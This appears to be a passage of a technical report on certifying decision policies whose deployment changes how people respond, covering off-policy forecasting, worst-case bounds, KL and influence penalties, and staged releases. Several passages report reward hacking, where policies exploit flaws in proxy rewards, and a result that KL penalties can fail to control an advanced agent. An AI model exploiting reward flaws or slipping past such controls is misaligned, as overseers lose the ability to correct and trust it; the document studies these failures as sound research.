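People's behaviour may already be drifting under the old policy, and the drift contains information about how the policy affects them. OPEN, an estimator from Chandak and colleagues, tries to use it. In their robot example, walking earns 8 a day and running earns 10, but each day of running cuts later returns by 5%.

Suppose the logging policy runs on 20% of days and the candidate would run on 80%. With a new robot, the candidate would average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 on its first day.

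OPEN first uses importance sampling to estimate what the candidate would have earned on each day in the log. A day of running gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a day of walking gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The estimate for a new robot's first day is therefore 40 if it ran and 2 if it walked. These estimates average to the correct value, 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2 = 9.6, but each one is far from it.

On average the estimates fall by 1% a day, because the robot was running on one day in five. Extrapolating this trend would be a mistake, since it reflects the wear caused by the logging policy's habits. OPEN therefore applies the weights a second time, multiplying each day's estimate by the weight of the day before. Chandak and colleagues prove that

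$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[J_{i+1}(\pi)\,\big|\,J_i(\pi)=j\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\rho_i\,\hat{J}_{i+1}(\pi)\,\big|\,M_i=m\big] ,$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is the candidate's expected return on day $i$, $\hat{J}_i(\pi)$ is its estimate, $\rho_i$ is that day's weight, and $m$ is any condition of the robot in which the candidate's return would be $j$. In the example, returns keep 95% of their value after a day of running and all of it after a day of walking, so the reweighted average is

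$$0.2 \times 4 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.25 \times 1 = 0.96 .$$

The candidate would therefore lose 4% a day, not 1%.

OPEN next fits a regression to the daily estimates to learn how one day's return depends on the previous day's. The estimates are noisy, and noise in a regression's input biases the result, even with unlimited data. In this example, an ordinary regression would put the daily loss at about 8.5%. OPEN corrects the bias by using the estimate from one day earlier as an instrumental variable, a quantity that is correlated with the true input but not with its noise. A robot in good condition yesterday is probably in good condition today, but chance errors in today's estimate are uncorrelated with yesterday's estimate. OPEN predicts today's estimate from yesterday's, which removes much of the noise, then uses that prediction as the regression's input. With enough data, this recovers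 the correct loss of 4%.

Finally, OPEN applies the fitted relation repeatedly to forecast later days. If the candidate would earn 9 on its first day in use, OPEN forecasts about 6.0 ten days later, whereas extrapolating the 1% trend from the logs would give 8.1.

### How well the forecasts work

In one demonstration by Chandak and colleagues, a robot mostly walked for 2,000 days and then switched to a policy that made it run more often. Using data from only the first 2,000 days, OPEN correctly forecast that returns would fall faster after the switch.

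Chandak and colleagues also tested OPEN in four simulations: the robot, a mountain car whose engine weakens with hard use, an air ambulance service, and a diabetes treatment programme. The ambulances wear out as they fly, and demand for them also changes for reasons unrelated to their use. The diabetes patients change over time regardless of their treatment. In each simulation, they compared OPEN with ordinary weighted importance sampling, which ignores change, and with an estimator that extrapolates trends but treats them as independent of the policy.

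Weighted importance sampling worked well when nothing was changing, but its bias grew as changes became faster. The trend-based estimator did better, and OPEN generally did best. OPEN outperformed the trend-based estimator even on diabetes treatment, where the policy did not influence the changes. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the trend-based estimator's sensitivity to its settings, so OPEN's advantage elsewhere may not come entirely from modelling the policy's influence. When conditions changed quickly, OPEN's forecasts sometimes varied widely.

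The method assumes that the process behind the changes is fixed. The robot's condition can change every day, but a day of running must always have the same kind of effect on a robot in a given condition. The candidate's recent returns must also be enough to predict that effect. Two robots with the same expected return today must, on average, deteriorate equally after the same kind of day, even if one has worn motors and the other has a failing battery. OPEN can use several past days instead of one, which makes this second requirement easier to satisfy.

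OPEN produces a single forecast without a confidence interval. Chandak and colleagues write that using it as it stands in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible". A practitioner therefore has to choose between confidence intervals that assume a stable environment and a forecast that allows for change but has no interval.

Later work has filled only part of this gap. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive confidence intervals and tests for settings in which predictions influence outcomes, and show how to narrow the intervals by combining a small set of known outcomes with many machine predictions. These intervals are for a model's parameters, but the hospital needs one for its harm rate. The estimator in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* forecasts a policy's value at a chosen future date by giving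 weight to records that share a feature with that date, such as the season or day of the week. A shop could use past Decembers to forecast how a new recommender would do next December. But the method assumes that rewards depend on the date, the customer and the action, not on which policy the shop has been using, so it cannot represent customers whose habits the recommender changes.

### Responses to actions and responses to policies

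Suppose the hospital, under close supervision, randomly replaces a few of the old tool's recommendations with wrong ones of the kind $\pi$ would give, and clinicians catch 90% of them. That result can be correct even if they catch only 60% after six months with $\pi$, because the catch rate $c(a, h)$ depends on both the wrong recommendation $a$ and the history $h$ of advice the clinician has received. The experiment measures $c(a, h_\beta)$, where $h_\beta$ is a history produced by the old tool, but certifying $\pi$ requires $c(a, h_\pi)$, where $h_\pi$ is a history produced by $\pi$.

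Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that when people influence each other, ordinary records can have an advantage over individual experiments. If friends tend to resemble each other, they also tend to receive similar predictions, so an estimate from the records can include some of their influence on one another. An experiment that changes only one person's prediction leaves that influence out.

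People in the sample can also respond differently from everybody else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model generalises when its predictions affect the sample, the wider population, or both. In its worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population does the opposite. For example, a hospital's pilot ward might follow a tool's advice and make the tool look accurate, while other wards react against the advice. The paper proves bounds on the resulting error and finds a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

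In principle, OPEN can work out a long-run response from single actions by estimating how each day's actions change the next day and adding up the changes. But when trust changes gradually, the daily effect may be too small to measure. Suppose each working day with $\pi$ lowers the catch rate by 0.3 percentage points, so that it falls from 90% to 60% over 100 working days. Under Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula, an even chance of detecting the first day's drop, from 90% to 89.7%, requires about 78,000 pieces of wrong advice per group. Only 2% of the advice is wrong, so each group would need about 3.9 million recommendations.

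Trust may also change unevenly. Clinicians might check every recommendation carefully for two months, find few errors and then stop checking, or a single dramatic mistake might make them suspicious of everything the tool recommends. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite 2024 work by Góis and colleagues in which inaccurate predictions make people trust a model less, which changes how strongly they respond to it. The basic theory that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey assumes that deploying a given model always leads to the same distribution of data, whatever came before, so it leaves out the difference between a clinician's first week with a tool and their sixth month.

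Analyzing longer stretches of the log would capture slower effects, but suitable stretches are rare. If a robot runs on a random 20% of days, it will run every day in only about one ten-day stretch in ten million. Suitable stretches are even rarer in hospital logs, because clinicians receive many recommendations a day.

### Brief and sustained exposure on online platforms

Online platforms have the best evidence on how much of a slow response short experiments miss, because they sometimes keep an experiment running for months after getting early results. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected this evidence at a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision at two weeks matched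 the decision at two months in 95% of cases.

So the long-run response does not routinely overturn what a brief experiment shows. But the exceptions cluster around changes in the quality of what users see:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones | Time spent fell | Higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking | Most measures of activity were higher after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
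| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was up after three months |

When Bing's engineers deliberately made its search results worse, users at first worked harder to complete their searches, then lost confidence and came back less often. This resembles the clinicians' case in reverse, with trust falling slowly in response to many individual results.

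Even when an effect keeps its sign, its size can change a great deal over time. On the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges initially raised daily use by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Such errors may not matter to a platform that is only deciding whether to launch a feature, but they matter to a hospital that limits its harm rate to 0.5%, because a rate that doubles from 0.3% to 0.6% exceeds that limit.

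The 95% figure from Netflix may also be too optimistic for a new kind of tool, because most platform experiments test adjustments to a product people already know. Sigerson and colleagues report that a measure's early value can be a poor guide to its later value after a radical change or the launch of a new product. Statistical forecasts from ordinary usage data were also unreliable in a 21-month Pandora experiment, where several methods gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

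Microsoft looks for slow change within the experiment itself. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a test for user learning, an effect that grows or fades as people get used to a change. If the test detects user learning, its developers usually recommend running the experiment for longer. If the effect is still changing gradually, they track it and extrapolate the curve. The extrapolation works only if users keep adapting as they have so far, and collecting the initial data requires exposing some users to the new version for weeks.

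## Worst-case bounds and limits on a policy's influence

An organisation that cannot estimate how people will respond to a policy can instead assume a limit on the response. It calculates the worst return the policy could produce in any environment within that limit, and certifies the policy only if that return is good enough. The calculation needs no model of clinicians or users, but the certificate is reliable only if the actual response stays within the assumed limit.

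### The worst-case loss

Let $V(s)$ be the candidate's expected return from state $s$ in $M(\beta)$, and $V'(s)$ its expected return from the same state in $M(\pi)$. The worst-case loss $\Delta$ is the largest gap between the two in any state. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and are discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, so no return can exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

Suppose deployment changes each reward by at most $\varepsilon_r$, and the transition probabilities from each state by at most $\varepsilon_P$ in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If $\varepsilon_P$ is 0.01, the probability of any event at the next step changes by at most one percentage point.

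Over a single step, the rewards can differ by $\varepsilon_r$. The new transition probabilities can also move a share $\varepsilon_P$ of the probability from the best next state to the worst, which costs at most $\varepsilon_P R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. From the next state onwards, the returns in the two environments can differ by up to $\Delta$ again. The last two losses arrive one step later, so each is multiplied by $\gamma$:

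$$\Delta \le \varepsilon_r + \gamma\,\frac{\varepsilon_P R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta .$$

Solving for $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\varepsilon_r + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right] .$$

This is a form of the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 to bound the error from using an imperfect model of an environment. Some versions, such as the one in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), add up the absolute differences in probability. That makes the distance twice as large, so their formula has an extra factor of one half.

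Subtracting $\Delta$ from the lower confidence bound computed from the logs gives a valid lower bound on the candidate's return after deployment, provided the environment stays within the assumed limits.

### Why long horizons make the certificate empty

Suppose rewards do not change, $R_{\max}$ is 1 and $\varepsilon_P$ is 0.01. The bound then depends only on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Highest possible return | Standard bound on the loss | Tightest possible bound |
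|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, an analyst whose logs support a lower bound of 8 can still certify a return of at least 7.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a lower bound of 80 falls to −19, which is uninformative because the return cannot be negative.

A discount factor of $\gamma$ gives a policy an effective horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and the standard bound grows with the square of this horizon. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives a similar bound by adding up the errors made at each step, which makes it easier to see why the growth is quadratic. A longer horizon gives the change more chances to send the policy to a bad state, and each bad state also does more harm because its consequences last longer. The highest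 possible return grows only in proportion to the horizon.

Part of the problem is a wasteful proof. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, the standard argument lets the change displace another 1% of the probability at every step, until it has displaced more than all of it. They instead track how much the two environments' distributions over states still overlap. At least 99% of the overlap survives each step, so about 37% is left after 100 steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives

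$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_P)} ,$$

which produces the last column of the table.

Lobel and Parr construct an example that reaches this bound, so it cannot be tightened without further assumptions. In the original environment, the policy starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and stays there forever. In the changed environment, it has a 1% chance at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a small chance each day that clinicians permanently stop checking.

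To keep the loss below 5% of the highest possible return at a discount factor of 0.99, the analyst would have to assume that no transition probability moves by more than about 0.05 percentage points. Such an assumption about people would be hard to defend.

The bound also assumes that the response is equally bad in every state. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that averages the change over the states the policy visits. If deployment shifts probabilities by 0.1 in only 1% of visits, and the discount factor is 0.9, the standard bound on the loss is 9 out of a possible 10. The averaged bound is 0.18, even though its constant is twice as large. To use it, the analyst has to know where the response will occur as well as how large it could be.

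### A condition the hospital can monitor

The hospital in the invented example knows much more than the general bound uses. It knows that the response acts through the clinicians' catch rate, and how that rate affects patients. Its certificate can therefore rest on the condition worked out earlier, that with wrong advice in 2% of cases, harm stays within the 0.5% limit as long as clinicians catch at least 75% of the wrong advice. The hospital cannot prove in advance that they will, but it can check whether they do once the policy is in use.

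The required catch rate depends on how often the advice is wrong, so the hospital has to monitor both rates. If wrong advice rises to 3% because the mix of patients changes, clinicians must catch 83% of it. The original 2% is also an estimate. If its upper confidence bound is 2.2%, a conservative certificate should require a catch rate of 77%.

Monitoring the catch rate takes a lot of work because a record of overrides shows only the errors that clinicians noticed. Independent reviewers have to look for wrong advice among all the recommendations. At an error rate of 2%, they need to review about 5,000 recommendations to find 100 wrong ones. If clinicians caught 90 of those, the 95% lower bound on the catch rate is about 84%, and the condition holds comfortably. If they caught 80, the lower bound is about 72%, and the hospital cannot tell whether it still meets the condition.

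Patients are at risk while the hospital collects evidence. If the catch rate has already fallen to 60%, about 40 of those 5,000 patients will be harmed, more than the limit of 25. The hospital could collect evidence faster by planting wrong recommendations and intercepting them before they reach a patient, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

### Where the assumed limit comes from

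Theorists usually make a sensitivity assumption, under which rewards and transition probabilities change by at most a constant times the distance between the old policy and the new one. Mandal and colleagues measure that distance by how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, while *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the policies directly. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) explain that such limits allowed earlier work to guarantee that repeated retraining converges.

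Those guarantees assume the sensitivity constant is known, but a hospital cannot estimate it from its logs. Sensitivity measures how much clinicians' behavior changes when the policy changes, so estimating it requires data from at least two policies, and the logs come from only one. The benign and harmful hospitals had identical logs, even though their clinicians responded very differently to the new policy.

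Records from several earlier tools would give a lower bound on the sensitivity, but not the upper bound that a certificate needs. If the catch rate fell by three points when the hospital last replaced its tool, the sensitivity is at least large enough to explain that fall. The next replacement could still provoke a much stronger reaction.

### Staying close to the logging policy

If sensitivity has a known ceiling, an organisation can limit the response by limiting how far the candidate departs from the logging policy. Developers do this by subtracting a penalty from the candidate's reward during training. The penalty is often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Chatbot developers commonly use it to keep a model close to its earlier version while training it on human ratings.

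Without a limit on how much a policy can influence its environment, a new policy's closeness to the old one guarantees very little. Suppose the hospital's old tool gave absurd advice for 1% of patients, and the new policy omits that advice but agrees with the old one on the other 99%. The absurd advice may have kept clinicians alert, and without it their catch rate might fall from 90% to 60%. An analyst who assumed that the rate falls by at most five points for each 1% of advice that changes would have predicted a rate of at least 85% and certified the new policy.

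Policies that choose similar actions can also reach very different states, even if the environment doesn't respond to them. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied policies trained on a proxy reward, which only approximates what the designers want. In a simulation of patients with diabetes, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy whose doses stayed close to the original policy's gave slightly less insulin each time, and over many doses the patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

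Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on differences in actions with penalties on differences in the states and actions a policy reaches. These are the true rewards from three of their simulations, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands, and each penalty row gives the best result from the versions tested:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
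| None (the original policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy reward, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy reward, penalty on states reached | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse caused by optimising the proxy alone. But the penalty on actions gave essentially no improvement over the original policy in the pandemic and glucose simulations. The penalty on states reached did better, though in the pandemic simulation it achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. These figures somewhat overstate what a developer could achieve, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a developer would not have.

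Applying the better penalty requires knowing which states the candidate will reach. Laidlaw and colleagues could run their policies in the simulator to find out. An organisation with only logs has to predict those states using the old transition probabilities, which deployment may change.

Sometimes a penalty for distance from the original policy fails at every strength. Suppose the original policy scores 10 on the observed reward, a real improvement at distance 2 scores 12, and a policy at distance 3 that exploits a flaw in the reward scores 20. The improvement beats the original policy only if the penalty is less than 1 per unit of distance, but it beats the exploit only if the penalty is more than 8. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested for this conflict in four small gridworlds, using a penalty on states reached, and in many cases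 found no strength that put the good policy first.

When the logging policy is human judgement, developers also have to learn a model of it from records and keep the candidate policy close to that model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that using a KL penalty to do this can fail to control a sufficiently advanced agent when the model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. They thought the systems of the time were too weak to show the exact failure, but their experiment with a language model gave some evidence that the result matters in practice.

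### Restricting the policy's scope

An organisation can also limit the damage from a response by using the policy only where even the worst response would be tolerable. Suppose the hospital finds that its new policy gives wrong advice to 0.4% of routine patients, who make up 60% of the total, and to 4.4% of the rest. The overall rate is still 2%. If the hospital uses the policy only for routine patients, the certificate doesn't need to assume that clinicians catch any errors, because at most 0.4% of those patients are harmed by the policy's advice even if clinicians stop checking it altogether.

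This means the hospital gives up the policy's advice on its most difficult patients, where clinicians may need help most. The certificate can also fail if the response to the policy spreads beyond the permitted cases. Clinicians who get used to accepting good advice about routine patients may become less careful with everyone else. The fall in Polish endoscopists' unaided detection rate would be an example if the AI tool caused it, because it happened in examinations where the tool was off. Staff might also start describing difficult patients as routine to get the policy's advice, which would then be wrong more often.

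### Penalising predicted influence

A developer who can predict how a policy will change people can penalise the change directly. Carroll and colleagues did this in the simulated recommender whose preference shifts they measured. They first name some "safe shifts", changes in preference that they trust not to be harmful, and then reward the recommender for choices that also suit the preferences users would have under those shifts. Over a user's history, the recommender maximises the expected sum of

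$$\hat r(u_t^{\pi}) + \nu_1\,\hat r(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{rand}}) ,$$

where $\hat r$ scores the items that users chose, by their current preferences $u_t^{\pi}$, their initial preferences $u_0$, and the preferences $u_t^{\text{rand}}$ they would have developed with a random recommender. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalty, and in the experiments all three scores counted equally.

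The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% but more than doubled the total of the three scores. That total includes the quantities the recommender was trained to increase, so the rise mainly shows that the training worked. Whether users are better off depends on which shifts are chosen as safe. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that any list of safe shifts is likely to be incomplete, so the method will also penalise some harmless changes.

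The penalty fails when the prediction behind it is wrong, and predictions were least accurate for the recommender that changed its users most. Developers can partly check the user model against logs. In the simulation, a wrong assumption about how users choose items also made the model worse at predicting their recorded choices. But a model can fit every choice made under the old recommender and still be wrong about how users will behave under the new one.

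Other penalties target influence on the world in general. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes attainable utility preservation, which penalises an action if it greatly changes how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. Such an action probably also affects the goal people care about. The paper replaces the usual fixed penalty with one that adjusts as the system runs, which gives a formal guarantee on the rate of violations. A certificate issued before deployment cannot use that adjustment because the feedback it needs does not exist yet.

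### Training that ignores gains from influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive to influence people without deciding which influence is good. They separate out the "delicate" part of the state, such as a user's political beliefs, for which it is hard to write a reward and which deliberate action can easily damage. The agent then maximises

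$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U \mid a,\ \mathrm{do}(Z = \bar z)\,\big] ,$$

where $U$ is the total reward, $a$ is the action and $Z$ is the delicate state. The value $\bar z$ is what $Z$ would have been under some default behaviour. Since the agent's own actions cannot change $\bar z$, it gains nothing in training by changing $Z$.

In their illustration, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, and the long path earns only 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10. An agent trained with the path-specific objective is scored as if the person were still on the path, so pushing would not raise its score. It takes the long path and gives up nine tenths of the reward. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. The objective therefore lets the agent adapt to changes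 in the delicate state without giving it an incentive to cause them.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service. Over 100 runs, interests drifted more slowly than with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more computing time. They still drifted because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even a random recommender changes their interests, and an accurate one changes them faster by showing the same topics repeatedly.

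The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. They regard proving stability as an open problem. They also show that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot identify the effects the objective depends on, although a simulator can supply them under further assumptions. Someone must also decide which parts of the state are delicate, which is an ethical choice.

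A path-specific objective is also a poor basis for a certificate. If the hospital treated its clinicians' attention as delicate and fixed the catch rate at its old value of 90%, it would calculate a harm rate of 0.2% however careless the clinicians became, which repeats the analysts' original mistake. Training with this objective could also make the policy worse. Inattentive clinicians let more errors through, so training on the harm that actually occurs would reward the policy for keeping them alert, and the path-specific objective removes that reward. The method suits a recommender better, because influence over people raises a recommender's score.

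## Staged release and certificates that expire

An organisation can also release the policy in small steps, measure how people respond to each, and certify only the next step rather than the whole deployment in advance. It still has to assume a limit on how much people will respond, but only to a small change, and each step gives it evidence about whether that assumption was right.

### Loosening a threshold in steps

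Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, describe such a procedure for a model with one adjustable threshold. Their example is a lender that approves applications automatically when a model predicts a low enough risk of serious delinquency, meaning badly overdue payments, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The threshold $\lambda$ sets how cautious the lender is. At $\lambda = 1$ it approves almost nothing automatically, so automatic approvals cause no losses, and the lender starts there. It then collects data and lowers the threshold as far as this condition allows:

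$$\hat R(\lambda_{\text{old}}, \lambda_{\text{new}}) + c + \tau\,(\lambda_{\text{old}} - \lambda_{\text{new}}) \le B .$$

$B$ is the highest loss the lender will accept. $\hat R$, an ordinary offline check, is the average loss that the new threshold would have produced on applicants who were responding to the old one. The term $c$ allows for sampling error. The last term allows for the applicants' response to the new threshold, where $\tau$ is the largest rise in loss, per unit change in the threshold, that the lender thinks this response could cause. After each step the lender collects new data and applies the condition again, stopping when the permitted steps become too small to be worth taking.

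Suppose the limit is 0.05, the measured loss is 0.02, the sampling error is 0.01 and the guard is 0.2 per unit. Suppose also that a slightly lower threshold would have produced the same loss on the recorded applicants. This leaves 0.05 − 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.02 for the applicants' response, so the lender can take a step of 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. If applicants then respond as strongly as the guard assumes, the loss is at most 0.05.

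Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, every threshold along the way keeps the loss within the limit and the final one is not needlessly strict. The proof requires $\tau$ to be at least as large as the true sensitivity. If the true sensitivity in the example is 0.5, the response to the same step adds 0.05 to the loss instead of 0.02. The loss then reaches 0.07 if the measured loss of 0.02 was exact, and up to 0.08 if sampling error hid another 0.01.

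The procedure would not correct this mistake because, as Li and colleagues write it, each round either lowers the threshold or leaves it unchanged. A lender that measured a loss of 0.07 would therefore stop and keep the unsafe threshold. Anyone unsure of the guard needs a separate rule for raising the threshold again.

The bad step lets the lender compare the loss it predicted at the new threshold, 0.02, with the loss it measured, 0.07. The difference of 0.05 over a step of 0.1 gives a sensitivity of 0.5. The lender could not have estimated this from a single policy's logs, though the estimate applies only between the old and new thresholds.

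A smaller first step would have been safer but less informative. With a step of 0.02, the same applicants' response would have added only 0.01 to the loss, which is no bigger than the sampling error. To measure that response with an error of 0.002, the lender would need about 25 times as many applicants, so a more cautious release requires more data and time.

### The credit experiment

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on a public set of credit records with simulated applicants. Each applicant could lower their predicted risk by up to 0.3, and did so whenever this would get them automatic approval. The loss was the share of all applications that the model approved automatically and that ended in serious delinquency. The limit on this loss was 0.3, the permitted error probability was 10%, and each round used 2,000 applicants. No lender would accept a loss that high, but nearly half of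 the applicants in this version of the data were delinquent, far more than in the original records.

Because they had written the rule for the applicants' response, they could calculate a ceiling of 1.38 on the sensitivity. With guards above that ceiling, the loss stayed within the limit, as the theorem guarantees. Smaller guards of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 also kept the final loss within the limit. As the guard fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the share of runs that ended outside the target range rose above 10%. Larger guards made the steps smaller and the process longer.

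A second experiment kept the real delinquency rate of about 6% but limited the average of the worst tenth of losses instead of the overall average. This is closer to what a regulator might want, since a low overall average can hide a few very large losses. But averaging only the worst tenth multiplies the effect of a response by up to ten, so the guard has to be ten times the sensitivity. Li and colleagues also raised the number of applicants per round to 10,000, because most applicants cause no loss and so reveal little about where to set the threshold.

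The simulated applicants respond immediately and completely, and the lender learns at once who became delinquent. A real lender might wait a year or more for that information and would have to wait again after every step.

### Why a learned policy is harder to release in steps

The lender's threshold is a single number, and one end of its range is known to be safe. The lender can therefore start at that end and move gradually towards more useful settings, measuring as it goes. It also helps that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any fixed set of applicants.

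A policy trained on logs may have millions of parameters whose values don't run from cautious to lax. Changing one can make the advice safer for some patients and more dangerous for others. There may be no series of safe policies leading from the hospital's old tool to the new one. Searching over many settings also quickly becomes impractical. Testing ten values of one threshold takes up to ten trials, but testing every combination of ten values for each of six settings takes up to a million.

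The hospital could still create a single setting, the share of patients for whom $\pi$ gives advice, and raise it to 5%, then 10%, and so on. That would limit the damage from each step, but it would not guarantee a smooth response, since clinicians might check the advice carefully while $\pi$ is new and relax once it supplies most of the advice. If the sharpest change comes between 50% and 60%, a guard based on measurements from the earlier steps will be too small. If the developers retrain $\pi$ halfway through, the hospital is releasing a different policy and has to start again.

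Li and colleagues accept that adjusting a threshold may work less well than retraining the whole model. Sometimes their procedure can guarantee only the safe setting it started from, which for the lender means reviewing every application by hand.

### What a pilot can miss

A pilot is the simplest staged release. An organisation tries the policy on a small group and extends it to everyone if the results are good. The pilot measures how people actually respond to the policy, but that response may change when the pilot becomes a full release.

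People inside and outside the pilot often share resources. Suppose, in another invented case, that the hospital tries $\pi$ on one of its ten wards. 2% of the advice is wrong, and ward clinicians catch 60% of these errors. A central pharmacy then checks every prescription. With only one ward using $\pi$, the pharmacists catch half of the remaining errors, and the harm rate is 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4%, within the limit of 0.5%. When all ten wards adopt $\pi$, the pharmacists have ten times as many suspicious prescriptions to investigate and catch only a tenth of the remaining errors. The harm rate rises to 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72%, even though the advice and the clinicians' checks on the original ward are the same as before. Choosing the pilot ward at random would not have prevented this.

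A pilot can also end too soon. Suppose clinicians' catch rate starts at 90% and falls by 0.3 percentage points each working day. Over a pilot of 20 working days, the catch rate averages about 87%, which gives a harm rate of 0.26%. The harm rate passes the limit after 50 days and reaches 0.8% by day 100. An analyst who plotted the pilot's daily results might notice the decline, but could easily mistake it for chance because there would be so few errors to count.

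People in a pilot may also respond in the opposite way from everyone else, the worst case that Rodemann and colleagues consider. If a company tests its routing app in San Francisco, drivers there might behave as the app predicts while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the reverse. To cover this possibility, the error bound has to combine the population's most damaging possible response with the sample's most favorable one.

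### The German job-seeker records

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their bounds with administrative records on German job seekers from 1975 to 2017. Employment agencies in many countries predict who will stay unemployed for a long time and offer training to the people at highest risk. If the training works, those people find jobs and the predictions turn out wrong.

One calculation uses 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. With 95% confidence, a model retrained on the changed records would have an error at most 0.3 higher in the whole population than on those records. That margin is wide, because the error is logistic loss, and a model that gives everybody a 50% risk has a loss of 0.69. Sampling accounts for only 0.01 of the margin. The other 0.29 comes from the 3% who changed, and a larger sample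 with the same share of changes would not reduce it.

A second calculation, which partly simulates the agency's decisions, assigns training to between 1% and 50% of 41,585 job seekers and assumes that everyone who gets training finds work. The bound on the model's error widens as the agency trains more people. A pilot that trains half of the agency's clients therefore supports a weaker forecast of how the model will perform elsewhere than a pilot that trains 1% of them.

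The records contain no predictions from a deployed model, so the 3% may have changed for other reasons. Rodemann and colleagues present the study only as an illustration. They also use the share of the sample that responded to estimate how many people in the population would respond. With 60,147 people, the sampling error in that share is tiny, and the share's upper limit is about 3.1%. But the estimate assumes that the rest of the population responds as often as the sample does. That assumption could fail if the agency ran its pilot only in Bavaria, or if the pilot took training places away from people outside it, and the pilot's data would not show the failure.

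### Retraining after each deployment

Developers often deal with a changed environment by retraining. They deploy a policy, collect data from the environment it creates, train a new policy on that data, and repeat.

Whether repeated retraining settles down depends on how strongly people respond to the predictions. Suppose a lender's default rate is 10% plus half of the rate it predicts, because it charges more interest when it predicts more defaults. If the lender predicts 10%, then 15% of borrowers default. It retrains and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The predictions converge on 20%, where they match the actual default rate. If the response were 1.2 times the prediction instead of half, each round would raise defaults by more than the last, from 22% to 36% to 54%, until nearly everybody defaulted.

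Retraining settles on an accurate prediction, but twice as many borrowers default as would if predictions had no effect.

For policies, Mandal and colleagues separate the two goals formally. A policy $\pi_S$ is stable if no other policy would do better in the environment that $\pi_S$ created:

$$V(\pi_S; M(\pi_S)) \ge V(\pi; M(\pi_S)) \quad \text{for every } \pi .$$

A policy $\pi^*$ is optimal if no other policy would do better in the environment that the other policy would create:

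$$V(\pi^*; M(\pi^*)) \ge V(\pi; M(\pi)) \quad \text{for every } \pi .$$

Data from $M(\pi_S)$ can confirm that a policy is stable, but not that it is optimal, since that depends on environments nobody has seen.

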